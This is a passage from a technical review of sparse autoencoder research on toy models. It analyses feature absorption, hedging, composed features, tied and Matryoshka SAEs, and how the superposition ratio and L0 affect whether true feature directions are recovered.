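| Two features, equal values | 1.00 | 0.71 |
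| Two features, independent values | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| One feature alone | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The last row is relevant to a further test, in which the researchers included samples with only one active feature. In the version they report, these samples made up 75% of the data. More of the lowest-loss SAEs found true features, but many still didn't, and no learning rate or L1 coefficient was reliably better.

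Anders and colleagues attribute composed features to the L1 penalty. The table supports this for the first two datasets but not for the 75% test, where the average total activation is 0.63 for the true directions and 0.77 for the diagonals. The true directions therefore have the lower penalty, as they do whenever more than about 22% of samples contain a single feature. The SAEs that still learned diagonals probably got stuck during training.

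Demian Till, whose earlier post had suggested that SAEs would learn common combinations, pointed out a similar problem in the comments. Many SAEs trained on the equal-value data hadn't even found the solution with the lowest training loss. He suspected that two dimensions leave too little room for training to escape poor solutions. Anders replied that larger dictionaries seemed to get stuck less often in preliminary runs.

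Till had also proposed adding a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions. This didn't help, because the diagonals are the true directions rotated by 45 degrees, so the angles between them are the same. When the penalty used absolute cosines, it sometimes made two decoder directions collapse onto each other.

### Is the experimenter's basis in the data?

Ali Shehper, commenting on the post, thought the diagonals should count as a success because the SAE had learned four directions in two opposite pairs, just as the network had. The plane spanned by $x_2$ and $y_1$ has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and the experimenters chose one of them when they labelled the inputs. The SAE receives only the hidden activations, which in Shehper's view contain no information about that choice.

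The objection is correct for the equal-value dataset. Every hidden vector lies on one of the two diagonals, and four features along the diagonals, firing one at a time, would produce exactly the same activations. No method could therefore tell from the activations which account the experimenters intended.

The independent-value dataset does contain information about the original features. Its hidden vectors fill a square evenly, and the sides of the square are perpendicular to the true directions, so a method that searches for statistically independent directions could find them. The L1 penalty instead favours directions along which the data are often close to zero. The data are spread evenly along a true direction, but the diagonals have a small advantage because the square is widest through its centre, which concentrates the data towards zero along them.

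A second commenter calculated the penalty for equal values, and the result matches the first row of the table. This explains the diagonals better than the commenter's other argument, that they were also the principal components, the directions of greatest variance. Variance can't be the reason, since the activations in both datasets vary equally in every direction.

Evan Anders accepted the criticism of the equal-value dataset. Anders wrote that its features were not the intended ones, so the SAE wasn't really learning composed features there. Anders also agreed with Shehper that a different basis could have generated the same data, but still thought a rotated basis would be a problem in a language model. In the toy example, adding and halving the diagonals gives back the original features. If an SAE had separate latents for the word "the" in three different contexts, there might be no simple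 way to recover a feature for "the".

"True feature" can mean either a variable that the toy network represents, whose direction $w_i$ we can read from the weights, or a direction that we can identify from the activations alone. The two directions are the same for sparse, independent features, which sometimes fire alone, but they can differ for features that always fire in pairs.

The toy network still uses the direction $w_i$ to compute output $i$, by projecting the hidden layer onto it. But an SAE is trained only on the hidden activations, so missing $w_i$ counts as a failure only if those activations contain enough information to find it. By this standard, the SAEs fail in the runs with 75% single features but not in the equal-value runs.

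### A feature that fires only with another

In Anders and colleagues' experiments, neither feature in a combination is more general than the other. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a hierarchy, in which a child feature fires only when its parent does. They used synthetic data with four perpendicular feature directions in 50 dimensions, so there was no superposition, and an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 fired on 25% of samples and the other three on 5% each, and each active feature had the value 1.

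When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four directions perfectly in both the encoder and the decoder. The researchers then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, keeping feature 1's overall firing rate at 5%. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder direction, but its encoder gained a negative component along $w_1$, so it no longer fired when feature 1 was on. The latent for feature 1 fired instead, and its decoder direction became a mixture of $w_0$ and $w_1$. The researchers call this absorption because the latent for feature 1 has absorbed feature 0's direction.

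A short calculation shows why the penalty favours this. When both features are on, $h = w_0 + w_1$, and correct latents have a total activation of 2. With absorption, the weights are

$$e_0 = w_0 - w_1, \qquad d_0 = w_0, \qquad e_1 = \sqrt2\,w_1, \qquad d_1 = \frac{w_0 + w_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

Latent 0 now returns $1 - 1 = 0$ and latent 1 returns $\sqrt2$, which reconstructs $h$ exactly with a total activation of 1.41. On samples with feature 0 alone, latent 0 still returns 1 and latent 1 still returns 0. The total activation of these two latents, averaged over all samples, falls from 0.30 to 0.27. There is no reconstruction error either way, so any positive L1 coefficient favours absorption.

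Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for every intermediate degree of absorption, but they let the decoder direction $d_1$ grow longer. The total activation on a sample with both features then falls from 2 to 1, which is a larger drop than an SAE with unit-length decoder directions would achieve. The follow-up post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* lists an activation of 1.42 for such a sample, close to $\sqrt2$.

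A test of decoder directions would fail the wrong latent. The latent for feature 1 fires exactly when that feature is on, but it fails the test with a cosine of 0.71. The latent for feature 0 passes perfectly, even though it doesn't fire on a fifth of the samples where feature 0 is on.

### Partial absorption

When the feature values are fixed, one latent can represent both features because they always appear in the same proportion. Chanin and colleagues next let the value of feature 0 vary slightly. The table shows the activations of the two latents on four samples.

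| Feature 0 | Feature 1 | Latent for feature 0 | Latent for feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The latent for feature 1 contributes a fixed amount of $w_0$, about 0.78, whatever the value of feature 0. The latent for feature 0 adds the rest. It can't subtract, so when feature 0 falls below 0.78, this latent switches off and the reconstruction contains slightly too much of $w_0$. The researchers call this partial absorption. A test that checks only whether a latent fires would often miss it, because the latent for feature 0 usually fires, but at about a fifth of the right strength.

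Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. In the follow-up post, feature 1 fired with feature 0 on 95% of its samples and alone on the other 5%. When both features were on, the latent for feature 0 dropped to 0.61 with an L1 coefficient of 0.005 and to zero with a coefficient of 0.02.

At the higher coefficient, the encoder for feature 1 also acquired a positive component of feature 0. The post does not explain why, but the activations suggest a reason. With $d_1$ halfway between the two directions, the best activation for latent 1 is 1.41 when both features are on and 0.71 when only feature 1 is on. To produce both values, the encoder has to add about 0.7 for feature 0 and use a negative bias to keep the latent off when only feature 0 is on. The reported activations, 1.40 and 0.70, are close to these values.

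Removing the L1 penalty doesn't prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE with 12 perpendicular features, where a child accompanied its parent 60% of the time. Absorption frees an active latent, which the SAE can use for another feature. On average, 2.14 features were active but $k$ was 2, so part of the mixing may have come from too low an L0, the problem that *Sparse but Wrong* describes.

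### Tied weights as a cure

Absorption changes only the encoder of one latent and only the decoder of another. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* therefore tied the encoder and decoder weights, and the SAE recovered all four true directions.

The post also reports a version of the test with ten features in nine dimensions, with directions as close to perpendicular as possible. The cosine between each pair was about 0.1 in absolute value. An untied SAE again absorbed feature 0 into the latent for feature 1. A tied SAE recovered all ten directions, but its reconstruction error was no longer zero, which is the drawback of tying described in the last section.

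Tying the encoder and decoder prevents absorption here because a latent must then use the same direction to detect a feature and to reconstruct it. For latent 0 to stay silent on $w_0 + w_1$, its direction must include a $-w_1$ component. It then adds that component to the reconstruction whenever feature 0 fires alone, and another latent has to correct the error. With two perpendicular tied latents, the alternative to the true directions is the pair of diagonals, $(w_0 - w_1)/\sqrt2$ and $(w_0 + w_1)/\sqrt2$. On Chanin and colleagues' data, the diagonals would have an average total activation of 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the true directions.

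By our calculation, the advantage of the true directions depends on how often the child (feature 1) fires when feature 0 is on. In these runs, that rate was 20%. Above 41%, the tied diagonals would have the lower penalty, assuming equal values, no biases and a small L1 coefficient. Training might still settle on the true directions, but they would no longer have the lower loss. The rate in the BatchTopK experiment was 60%, well above 41%.

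Tying the encoder and decoder weights also shouldn't prevent the composed features of Anders and colleagues, because a latent along one of their diagonals can use the same direction for both. The post notes that its experiments didn't include tied weights on that setup.

### Telling interference from absorption

A latent's encoder and decoder directions can therefore differ for two reasons. The first is that the encoder cancels interference between features whose directions overlap. This can happen even when the features fire independently, and it leaves the decoder directions correct. The second is absorption, which depends on features firing together and occurs even when their directions are perpendicular. Absorption distorts the decoder direction of the child feature's latent.

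When we know the true directions, the clearest test is to compute each encoder's response to the other features, $e_i \cdot w_j$. The table compares the last section's two features, which are 60 degrees apart, with the parent and child above. In both cases, $i$ is the latent whose encoder has tilted and $j$ is the other feature.

| Measurement | Cancelling interference | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
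| Overlap of the true directions, $w_i \cdot w_j$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Encoder response, $e_i \cdot w_j$ | 0 | −1 |
| Cosine of $d_j$ with $w_j$ | 1 | 0.71 |
| Latent $i$ when both features equal 1 | 1 | 0 |

Cancellation only brings the encoder response to zero, whereas absorption pushes it so far below zero that the child switches the parent's latent off. A negative response alone doesn't establish absorption, because in a pentagon even an untilted encoder has a response of $-0.809$ to two of the other features from the geometry alone. A test for absorption should therefore compare the response with $w_i \cdot w_j$ and also check the decoder direction $d_j$.

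Two control runs could confirm whether a gap comes from absorption or interference. The first keeps $W$ but draws the features independently, each with its original firing probability. This should remove a gap due to absorption but not one due to interference. The second keeps the firing pattern but assigns perpendicular directions in a larger space, which should remove a gap due to interference but not one due to absorption. The post's experiments already cover three of the four combinations, all except overlapping directions with independent firing.

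### When the true directions are unknown

On a language model, an experimenter can replace $w_j$ only with the learned direction $d_j$. This destroys the test. For the absorbed pair,

$$e_0 \cdot d_1 = \frac{(w_0 - w_1)\cdot(w_0 + w_1)}{\sqrt2} = 0,$$

which looks like perfect cancellation of interference. The result is the same for partial absorption. In fact, all the angles between the four encoder and decoder directions are exactly those we would expect for two correctly recovered, independent features 45 degrees apart.

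This weakens Costa and Tolooshams' evidence from Pythia-160M. In that model, latents that often fired together had overlapping decoder directions, but each latent's encoder barely responded to the others' decoder directions. Either cancelling interference or partial absorption would produce this pattern.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) has the same ambiguity. It reports a mean encoder-decoder cosine of 0.57, with lower values for features that closely resemble another feature, and attributes this to interference. Absorption would also produce this correlation, because it moves the child's decoder direction towards the parent's. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found an average cosine of about 0.8 for a set of SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. Values were lower throughout for SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. These figures don't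 show what causes the gap between encoder and decoder directions.

Firing patterns give some evidence of absorption, because fully absorbed latents never fire together, whereas two independent features sometimes do. But two real features that exclude each other could also produce this pattern. If the feature values are fixed, a parent and child produce exactly the same activations as two mutually exclusive features, one along $w_0$ and the other along $w_0 + w_1$. Shehper's objection therefore applies to the simplest absorption experiment too.

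To get around this, Chanin and colleagues used outside labels and tested how the language model used the directions. They chose a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word, and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to find the direction for each letter. In one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S did not fire on "short", but a latent specific to "short" did. The second latent's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

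Switching off the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from that latent, switching the latent off had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the model uses a general "starts with S" direction on this word, and that the SAE had moved that direction into the wrong latent. But the method needs labels for each concept. On this task it also stops working after layer 17, because the model has moved the spelling information to another position in the text.

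### Hedging in SAEs with too few latents

Every SAE in the absorption experiments had a latent for each feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when a feature has no latent of its own in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features. When the features fired independently, the latent learned the first correctly. When the second feature fired only with the first, the latent mixed in some of the second, by about the same amount in its encoder and its decoder. They call this hedging, and it reduces the reconstruction error because the latent captures part of both features.

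Hedging therefore corrupts directions without making the encoder and decoder differ, and tying the weights doesn't prevent it. For a tied latent without biases, we can calculate how far the best direction tilts when the L1 penalty is zero. In one of the paper's examples, the parent fires alone on 30% of samples and with its child on 10%. The tilt is 17 degrees, and the latent still passes the 0.90 threshold. Swapping the two rates increases the tilt to 40 degrees, and the latent fails.

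*Feature Hedging* reports that when features were correlated but not in a strict hierarchy, an SAE with a second latent and a low L1 coefficient recovered them perfectly, whether the correlation was positive or negative. Correlation alone therefore need not damage an SAE that has enough latents. With a strict hierarchy, however, adding the second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

The researchers also looked for hedging in language-model SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose components that the new latents represent. The effect was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but at 65,536 latents it was still above the random baseline.

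### Matryoshka SAEs and the untested cure

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) changed the loss instead of tying the weights. A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and reconstructs each sample several times, first from a small group of latents and then from larger groups that each contain the previous one. If the first group contains a parent's latent but not its child's, and the parent's latent fails to fire when the child is present, the first group's reconstruction has an error. On synthetic data with a tree of features in 20 dimensions, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered directions close to the true ones.

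The improvement carried over to Gemma-2-2B. On the first-letter task, with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, 70% compared with 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

The small first group of a Matryoshka SAE is in effect a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging. *Feature Hedging* points out that hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. In a toy example with one parent and three equally frequent children, giving the first group's loss a weight of 0.25 made the two errors nearly cancel. When the children fired at different rates, no single weight worked for all of them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nested loss doesn't guarantee that separate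 training runs find the same features.

Tied weights have had much less testing. The follow-up post tried them only on toy data, and no one appears to have published results on whether they reduce absorption in a language model. One commenter on the post warned that tying makes SAEs much less sparse on real problems. The post's author replied that some of the lost sparsity might have come from absorption, in which case losing it would be an improvement. A trial on the first-letter task could compare absorption rates in tied and untied SAEs at the same L0, but it would also need to check for hedging and composed features, which tying doesn't remove.

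## How the amount of superposition changes recovery

Published recovery results don't closely follow the superposition ratio, although adding features to a hidden layer of fixed size should make them harder for an SAE to separate. Bal's best SAE found all 22 directions at 2.75 features per dimension. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 3,500 SAEs on data with four features per dimension, and none found the full set. Recovery also depends on how many features are active at once and how the directions are arranged. Experiments that change the ratio usually change at least one of these too.

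### Features per dimension and features active at once

Suppose $k$ features are active on a sample and the true directions are random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions. A reading along $w_i$ picks up a false signal from each of the other active features. Since the squared cosine between two random directions averages $1/m$, the combined false signal is typically about $\sqrt{k/m}$ times the value of an active feature. With ten active features in 50 dimensions, this ratio is about 0.45, whether the layer holds 100 features or 1,000.

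The total number of features $n$ matters indirectly. If every feature fires with the same probability $p$, then the number of active features $k$ averages $np$, so doubling $n$ doubles both the superposition ratio and the average $k$. To double only the ratio, the experimenter would also have to halve $p$.

More features also give each one more chances of a close neighbour, but this effect is weak. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions overlap about as much as a billion directions would in 2,000 dimensions. In both cases a typical feature's largest absolute cosine with another feature is about 0.15, although the ratio is 21 in the first case and 500,000 in the second. (Their printed approximation, $\sqrt{\ln n/m}$, gives only 0.11 for the benchmark. It seems to lack a factor of 2 inside the root, which would bring it to 0.16.)

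The ratio has a more definite effect on the signs of the overlaps. In $m$ dimensions, at most $2m$ directions can have overlaps that are all zero or negative. A toy network can therefore avoid all positive interference up to a ratio of 2. At exactly 2, this is possible only if the features form antipodal pairs at right angles to one another. Above 2, some overlaps must be positive, as in the pentagon and in Bal's 22-feature network.

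A ratio of 2 is also a threshold for random directions. A ReLU latent without a bias can distinguish feature $i$ from every other feature that fires alone if some encoder direction has a positive inner product with $w_i$ and none with the rest. Wendel's theorem implies that such a direction exists for half of the features on average when $n = 2m$. With 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, it exists for almost none, so the latents need a negative bias.

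### The smallest possible overlap

As noted earlier, a feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least $n/m - 1$ on average. If we spread this total evenly over the $n-1$ other features and take the square root, we get the Welch bound, the least possible value of the largest overlap:

$$\mu \geq \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

The table gives the bound for 64 features. For comparison, we calculated the largest absolute cosine a typical feature would have with any other feature if the directions were random.

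| Hidden dimensions | Superposition ratio | Welch bound | Typical largest overlap, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.44 |

An arrangement can reach the bound only if every pair of directions has the same absolute overlap. In eight dimensions, at most 36 directions can meet this condition, so with 64 features the largest absolute overlap is always above 0.33.

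Training doesn't optimize for the Welch bound either. A toy network with 64 features and 32 hidden dimensions might learn 32 antipodal pairs, whose largest absolute overlap is 1, well above the bound of 0.13. So the bound, like other measures of absolute overlap, can't predict how well an SAE will do on a trained layer.

### When a sparse code is unique

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, use compressed sensing to state when the hidden layer determines which features are active. Their condition is the restricted isometry property mentioned earlier. For every $x$ with at most $K$ nonzero entries, it requires

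$$(1-\delta)\,|x|^2 \leq |Wx|^2 \leq (1+\delta)\,|x|^2,$$

where $\delta$ is a number below 1. In plain terms, no small group of directions may come close to cancelling out.

If the condition holds for $K = 2k$, at most one code with $k$ active features can produce a given $h$. If two different codes did, their difference $x$ would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries and $W$ would send it to zero, but the condition requires $|Wx|^2$ to be at least $(1-\delta)|x|^2$. By a standard theorem, if $\delta < \sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.41$ for $K = 2k$, we can find the code by choosing the one with the smallest total absolute activation among those that produce $h$. Longon and colleagues apply the same limit on $\delta$ to groups of $k$ features instead of $2k$, which is too weak for the theorem.

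The condition is hard to meet in small networks. For two unit-length directions, $\delta$ is their absolute cosine, so random directions at all three sizes in the table would exceed the 0.41 limit even with one active feature. The condition also can't hold once $2k$ exceeds $m$, because any $m+1$ directions in $m$ dimensions are linearly dependent. If 64 features each fire with probability 0.1, more than $m/2$ of them are active on 78% of samples for $m = 8$, on 19% for $m = 16$, and on almost none for $m = 32$.

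These limits describe the worst case, however. If any $m$ of the directions are linearly independent and the feature values vary continuously, a code with fewer than $m$ active features is almost always the sparsest one that produces its $h$. Finding that code could still require searching through a huge number of combinations.

Uniqueness also doesn't guarantee that an SAE will find the code. The theorem assumes that we know the directions and can solve an optimisation problem for each sample. An SAE has to learn the directions, and its one-layer encoder may be unable to compute the right code even when that code is unique (the amortisation gap). The sparsest code also doesn't necessarily minimise the training loss. A TopK SAE will use all $k$ of its latents if they reduce the error, and an L1 penalty measures total activation instead of the number of active latents.

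### Toy networks of three sizes

Longon and colleagues tested recovery on trained networks with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units. Each network had 64 features that fired with probability 0.1 and ranged in importance from 1 down to about 0.11. They trained two networks of each size from different random starting points, on about ten million samples, and then trained a TopK SAE with 64 latents on each network.

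Unlike the standard network, theirs have a ReLU on the hidden layer. The printed formula also has no ReLU on the output, which is hard to reconcile with their results. Without an output ReLU, the outputs of a network with 32 hidden units would span at most 32 dimensions, and the lowest loss would come from giving each of the 32 most important features its own unit and dropping the rest. Yet both trained networks of this size represented nearly all 64 features. Either the formula leaves out an output ReLU that the networks had, or training stopped well short of the best solution.

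The researchers checked the SAEs by comparing activations instead of directions. For each feature, they found the hidden unit and the SAE latent whose activations correlated best with the feature's values. The appendix plots these correlations as histograms, one for each of the six networks. In all six, the latents had a higher mean correlation than the hidden units, and the two distributions moved further apart as the networks grew.

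This fits the idea that recovery is easier at a lower ratio, but the average also includes features that the network dropped. No latent correlates with those features, however good the SAE is, and the smaller networks dropped more of them. Longon and colleagues attribute the wider separation in larger networks to those networks' greater capacity to represent features. The histograms therefore show that the latents were better than the hidden units at every network size, but not that the SAEs recovered a larger share of the represented features at lower ratios.

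Their main experiment tested whether the two networks of each size look more alike after an SAE separates their features. They expected the hidden units to agree poorly, because two networks can represent the same features but mix them differently. For example, a unit that responds equally to three independent features has a correlation of 0.58 with a unit that responds to one of them. When they compared the hidden units' weights on the shared features in the trained pairs, almost every unit had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network.

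The researchers then paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to maximise the average correlation. As a control, they replaced one trained SAE with a random one of the same design. The latents of the trained SAEs agreed substantially more than the hidden units did in networks with 16 or 32 hidden units, but less in networks with 8. At 32, their agreement approached the maximum of 1. Longon and colleagues suspect that agreement fell at 8 because the two networks represented few of the same features, in which case even perfect SAEs would disagree.

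Their explanation is plausible but untested. Interference is also strongest at eight hidden units, so the SAEs may have recovered the features less well there. Scoring only the latents that match features represented in both networks would help separate the two explanations. A second measure used linear regression to predict one network's latents from the other's. On this measure, agreement improved only at 32 units and fell at 8 and 16. The researchers attribute the decrease to errors in the two SAEs adding up.

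### Bal's sweep of the superposition ratio

Bal varied the ratio more systematically, but only to study the toy networks themselves. He trained networks with 20, 40, 80 and 160 features at seven levels of sparsity, with three seeds for each combination. All the networks had 20 hidden dimensions and equally important features. The table shows the share of features that he classed as having a dimension to themselves ($D_i > 0.9$).

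| Firing probability $p$ | 40 features | 80 features | 160 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 51% | 47% |
| 0.2 and below | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the percentages in Bal's table are taken literally, superposition begins at a higher firing probability with 40 features than with 80 or 160. Bal claims the opposite in the caption, that more features per dimension require less sparsity. But many of the percentages are impossible under the original definition of $D_i$, which allows at most 22 features to have a $D_i$ above 0.9 in 20 dimensions.

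Bal's version of the formula gives 1 for every feature when a network only projects its inputs onto a subspace, so the table is better read as showing when the networks stop behaving like a linear projection. All of them had stopped by $p = 0.2$, which is the most reliable finding of the sweep.

Bal's networks with 20 features were undertrained at $p = 0.01$, and the same problem appeared at $p = 0.05$, where about 8% of features wrongly looked superposed until he trained for longer. A study of recovery across ratios would also need to check whether longer training changes its results. Otherwise, the rarest features could seem harder to recover only because the toy network hadn't finished learning them.

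Bal calls the arrangement of 160 features at $p = 0.01$ diffuse sharing, because each feature overlaps a little with many others. From the rounded values he reports, we estimate a typical absolute cosine of about 0.22 between two features, which matches random directions and is slightly above the Welch bound of 0.21. The network still reconstructed its inputs fairly well, with a loss of 0.136. The same number of dimensions can therefore hold features in separate pairs at one ratio and in a nearly random arrangement at another.

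Bal trained all his toy SAEs on the separate 22-feature network, not on the networks in this sweep, so they show how recovery changes with L0 at only one ratio. Training SAEs on the sweep's networks wouldn't isolate the effect of the ratio either, because at $p = 0.05$ the average number of active features rises from one with 20 features to eight with 160. Setting $p = 1/n$ would keep the average at one.

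### How sparse the features must be

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proves a theorem about exact recovery for tied SAEs without biases or a sparsity penalty, trained on a hidden layer with no positive overlaps. As $p$ approaches zero, an SAE whose weights match the toy network's own reaches the lowest possible loss. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, this solution is also unique, apart from the order of the latents.

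As $p$ approaches zero, almost every sample with any active feature has only one, and the proof relies on this. The paper gives no numerical threshold, but we can calculate how close a given dataset is to this limit. With 200 features, the share of non-empty samples that contain a single feature is 31% at $p = 0.01$, 90% at $p = 0.001$ and 99% at $p = 0.0001$. Samples have on average 2, 0.2 and 0.02 active features at these values, so a small $p$ isn't enough if there are many features. The theorem also requires that there are no positive overlaps, which restricts it to ratios of 2 or less.

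The paper uses "full recovery" to mean that the latents return the correct feature values, a stricter standard than directional recovery. In one of its examples, three features form a triangle in two dimensions and have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. An SAE with exactly the right directions returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of the loss is unavoidable because the three directions add up to zero, so the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same hidden vector. An SAE can therefore have the right directions without returning the right values, which is why Bal's SAE could match all 22 directions although only 55% of his network's non-empty samples contain a single feature.

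The paper's experiment used a trained toy network with 20 hidden dimensions and ReLU SAEs with 200 latents. After training, the researchers switched on one feature at a time and counted how many features activated each latent. The average count fell clearly as the training data became sparser, which is the direction the theory predicts. The test always had one active feature, so the improvement must have come from the weights that the SAE, and presumably the toy network, learned from sparser data. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of having fewer active features from that of arranging them differently.

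For less sparse features, the paper proposes giving less weight in the SAE's loss to hidden units that mix more features, using each unit's variance as a guide. This reduced the error in the recovered feature values at low sparsity. But in a toy network with a linear hidden layer, the benefit could depend on the arbitrary rotation that training produced.

### A failure at four features per dimension

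Plascencia followed an experiment specified in a research agenda by Lionel Levine, using synthetic data with 256 features that had random directions in 64 dimensions. In the basic version, each feature fired with probability 1/32, so eight were active on average, and active values were uniform between 1 and 2. In other versions, some features could fire only when a parent feature did, to test when an SAE merges a feature with its parent.

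The SAEs had a ReLU encoder, unit-length decoder directions and an L1 penalty. Full recovery required a separate latent for each of the 256 features, with a signed cosine of at least 0.95. The first 200 SAEs covered ten combinations of penalty, number of latents and share of parent-child pairs, with 20 random starts each. None achieved full recovery or merged a pair. At least one feature had a match in 44 of the runs, though there were only 215 matches out of a possible 51,200. The paper's conclusion that no latent was close to any true feature is therefore too strong.

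The SAEs learned something about the feature directions. The median feature's best cosine was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with about 0.34 for 256 random decoder directions. With 512 latents and a moderate penalty, an average of 34 features had a cosine of at least 0.90, which would almost never happen by chance in 64 dimensions. Increasing the number of latents from 256 to 512 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%.

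Plascencia ruled out two simple explanations. Doubling the training steps and replacing full-batch training with ordinary small batches each barely changed the result at the penalty with the best median cosine. Because small-batch training was faster, Plascencia could then run all 165 combinations in the specification, which added 3,300 SAEs. None achieved full recovery, though 1,100 of them couldn't have, because they had only 128 latents. The highest average share of matched features was 4.6%. The share of parent-child pairs made little difference, but raising it also made the child features rarer, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

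A high L0 is a more likely explanation than the superposition ratio. Across the ten main settings, an average sample activated between 23% and 48% of the latents, or about 75 to 123 latents, which is more than the 64 hidden dimensions. An SAE with that many active latents can reconstruct every sample without using the true directions, as the section on decoder directions explained. Plascencia's SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, as Bal's did at high L0 despite little recovery.

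The penalties may have been too weak to prevent this. The strongest was less than half the weakest penalty that worked well in Conjecture's experiment, after converting to the loss used in this report and adjusting for feature values three times as large on average. But a still stronger penalty might not help, because raising the penalty to the highest value tested made the median cosine worse and left more latents active. A TopK SAE trained on the same data, with $k$ somewhat above eight, would be a more direct test.

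### Superposition at a larger scale

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the amount of superposition in their synthesized benchmark by raising the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With 16,384 features, the ratio of features to dimensions fell from 64 to about 11. The features and their firing pattern stayed the same, so this method separates the effect of the ratio from the effect of the number of active features better than adding features would. They trained five SAE designs, each with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 25.

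As superposition increased, four of the designs explained less of the variance in the activations. The matching-pursuit SAE, whose iterative encoder selects one latent at each step, explained more, but its decoder directions matched the true ones less well and its latents became worse detectors. The researchers conclude that it was fitting the overlaps between features instead of learning the features.

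The geometry supports their conclusion. Among 4,096 random directions, the closest to a given vector has a cosine similarity with it of about 0.22 in 256 dimensions, but only 0.09 in 1,536. Each step can therefore remove more of what remains when there are fewer dimensions, even if the chosen latent corresponds to no active feature.

At the standard size of 768 dimensions, superposition doesn't prevent accurate detection of the most common features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear classifiers on the activations, using the true feature labels, for the 4,096 most common features. The classifiers reached an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 means no missed or false detections. The best SAE reached about 0.88, so the SAEs failed to use some of the information that a linear classifier could extract from the activations.

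Superposition isn't the only cause of the gap. The benchmark also has correlated and hierarchical features, and the SAEs have one latent for every four features, which encourages the hedging described in the last section. The researchers also found that more variation in the strength of each feature improved the decoder directions but made the latents worse detectors. They suggest that strong activations make a direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference.

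### Comparing the results

The table compares the four experiments with SAEs trained at a known ratio. The false signal is $\sqrt{k/m}$, the value for random directions, so it is only a reference point for Bal's trained network.

| Experiment | Data | Ratio | Average active | False signal | Directional recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Synthesized | 2 | 5 | 0.14 | High average cosine |
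| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Synthesized | 21 | 34 | 0.21 | Partial |
| Plascencia | Synthesized | 4 | 8 or fewer | Up to 0.35 | At most 3.6% in the main runs (0.95 bar) |
| Bal | Trained | 2.75 | 1.1 | 0.37 | 11% to 100%, depending on L0 (0.90 bar) |

Recovery doesn't follow the ratio, since Plascencia's SAEs did far worse at a ratio of 4 than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's did at 21. It doesn't follow the false signal either, since Plascencia's and Bal's data have similar false-signal values, yet Bal's results alone cover almost the whole range from failure to success.

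The results are compatible once we take L0 into account. Both Bal's and Plascencia's SAEs failed when L0, the number of active latents, was above the hidden dimension. Most of the other experiments with good or partial recovery kept L0 well below it. But Bal had almost six latents per represented feature, compared with at most two for Plascencia. Bal also set a lower bar for recovery and used directions that a network had learned. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

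### Using an SAE to measure superposition

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* turns the problem around and uses an SAE to estimate how much superposition a layer has. The paper trains tied SAEs with an L1 penalty and calculates each latent's share $q_j$ of the total activation over many samples. From these shares it calculates an effective number of features,

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j \ln q_j\Big),$$

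and divides it by $m$. If five latents have equal shares, $F = 5$, so for the pentagon in two dimensions the measure is 2.5, the same as the superposition ratio.

When shares are unequal, $F$ is lower than the number of latents in use. Two latents with shares of 90% and 10% give $F = 1.38$, so rare or weak features count for less than common, strong ones. The measure can therefore fall below the superposition ratio even if the SAE has recovered every feature perfectly.

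On trained toy networks, the paper reports a correlation of 0.94 between this measure and the known amount of superposition. It also discusses a measure that needs no SAE, the sum of the squared column lengths of $W$ divided by $m$. This second measure depends on the column lengths, so it gives 3.6 instead of 2.5 for the pentagon setting with $|w|^2 = 1.447$.

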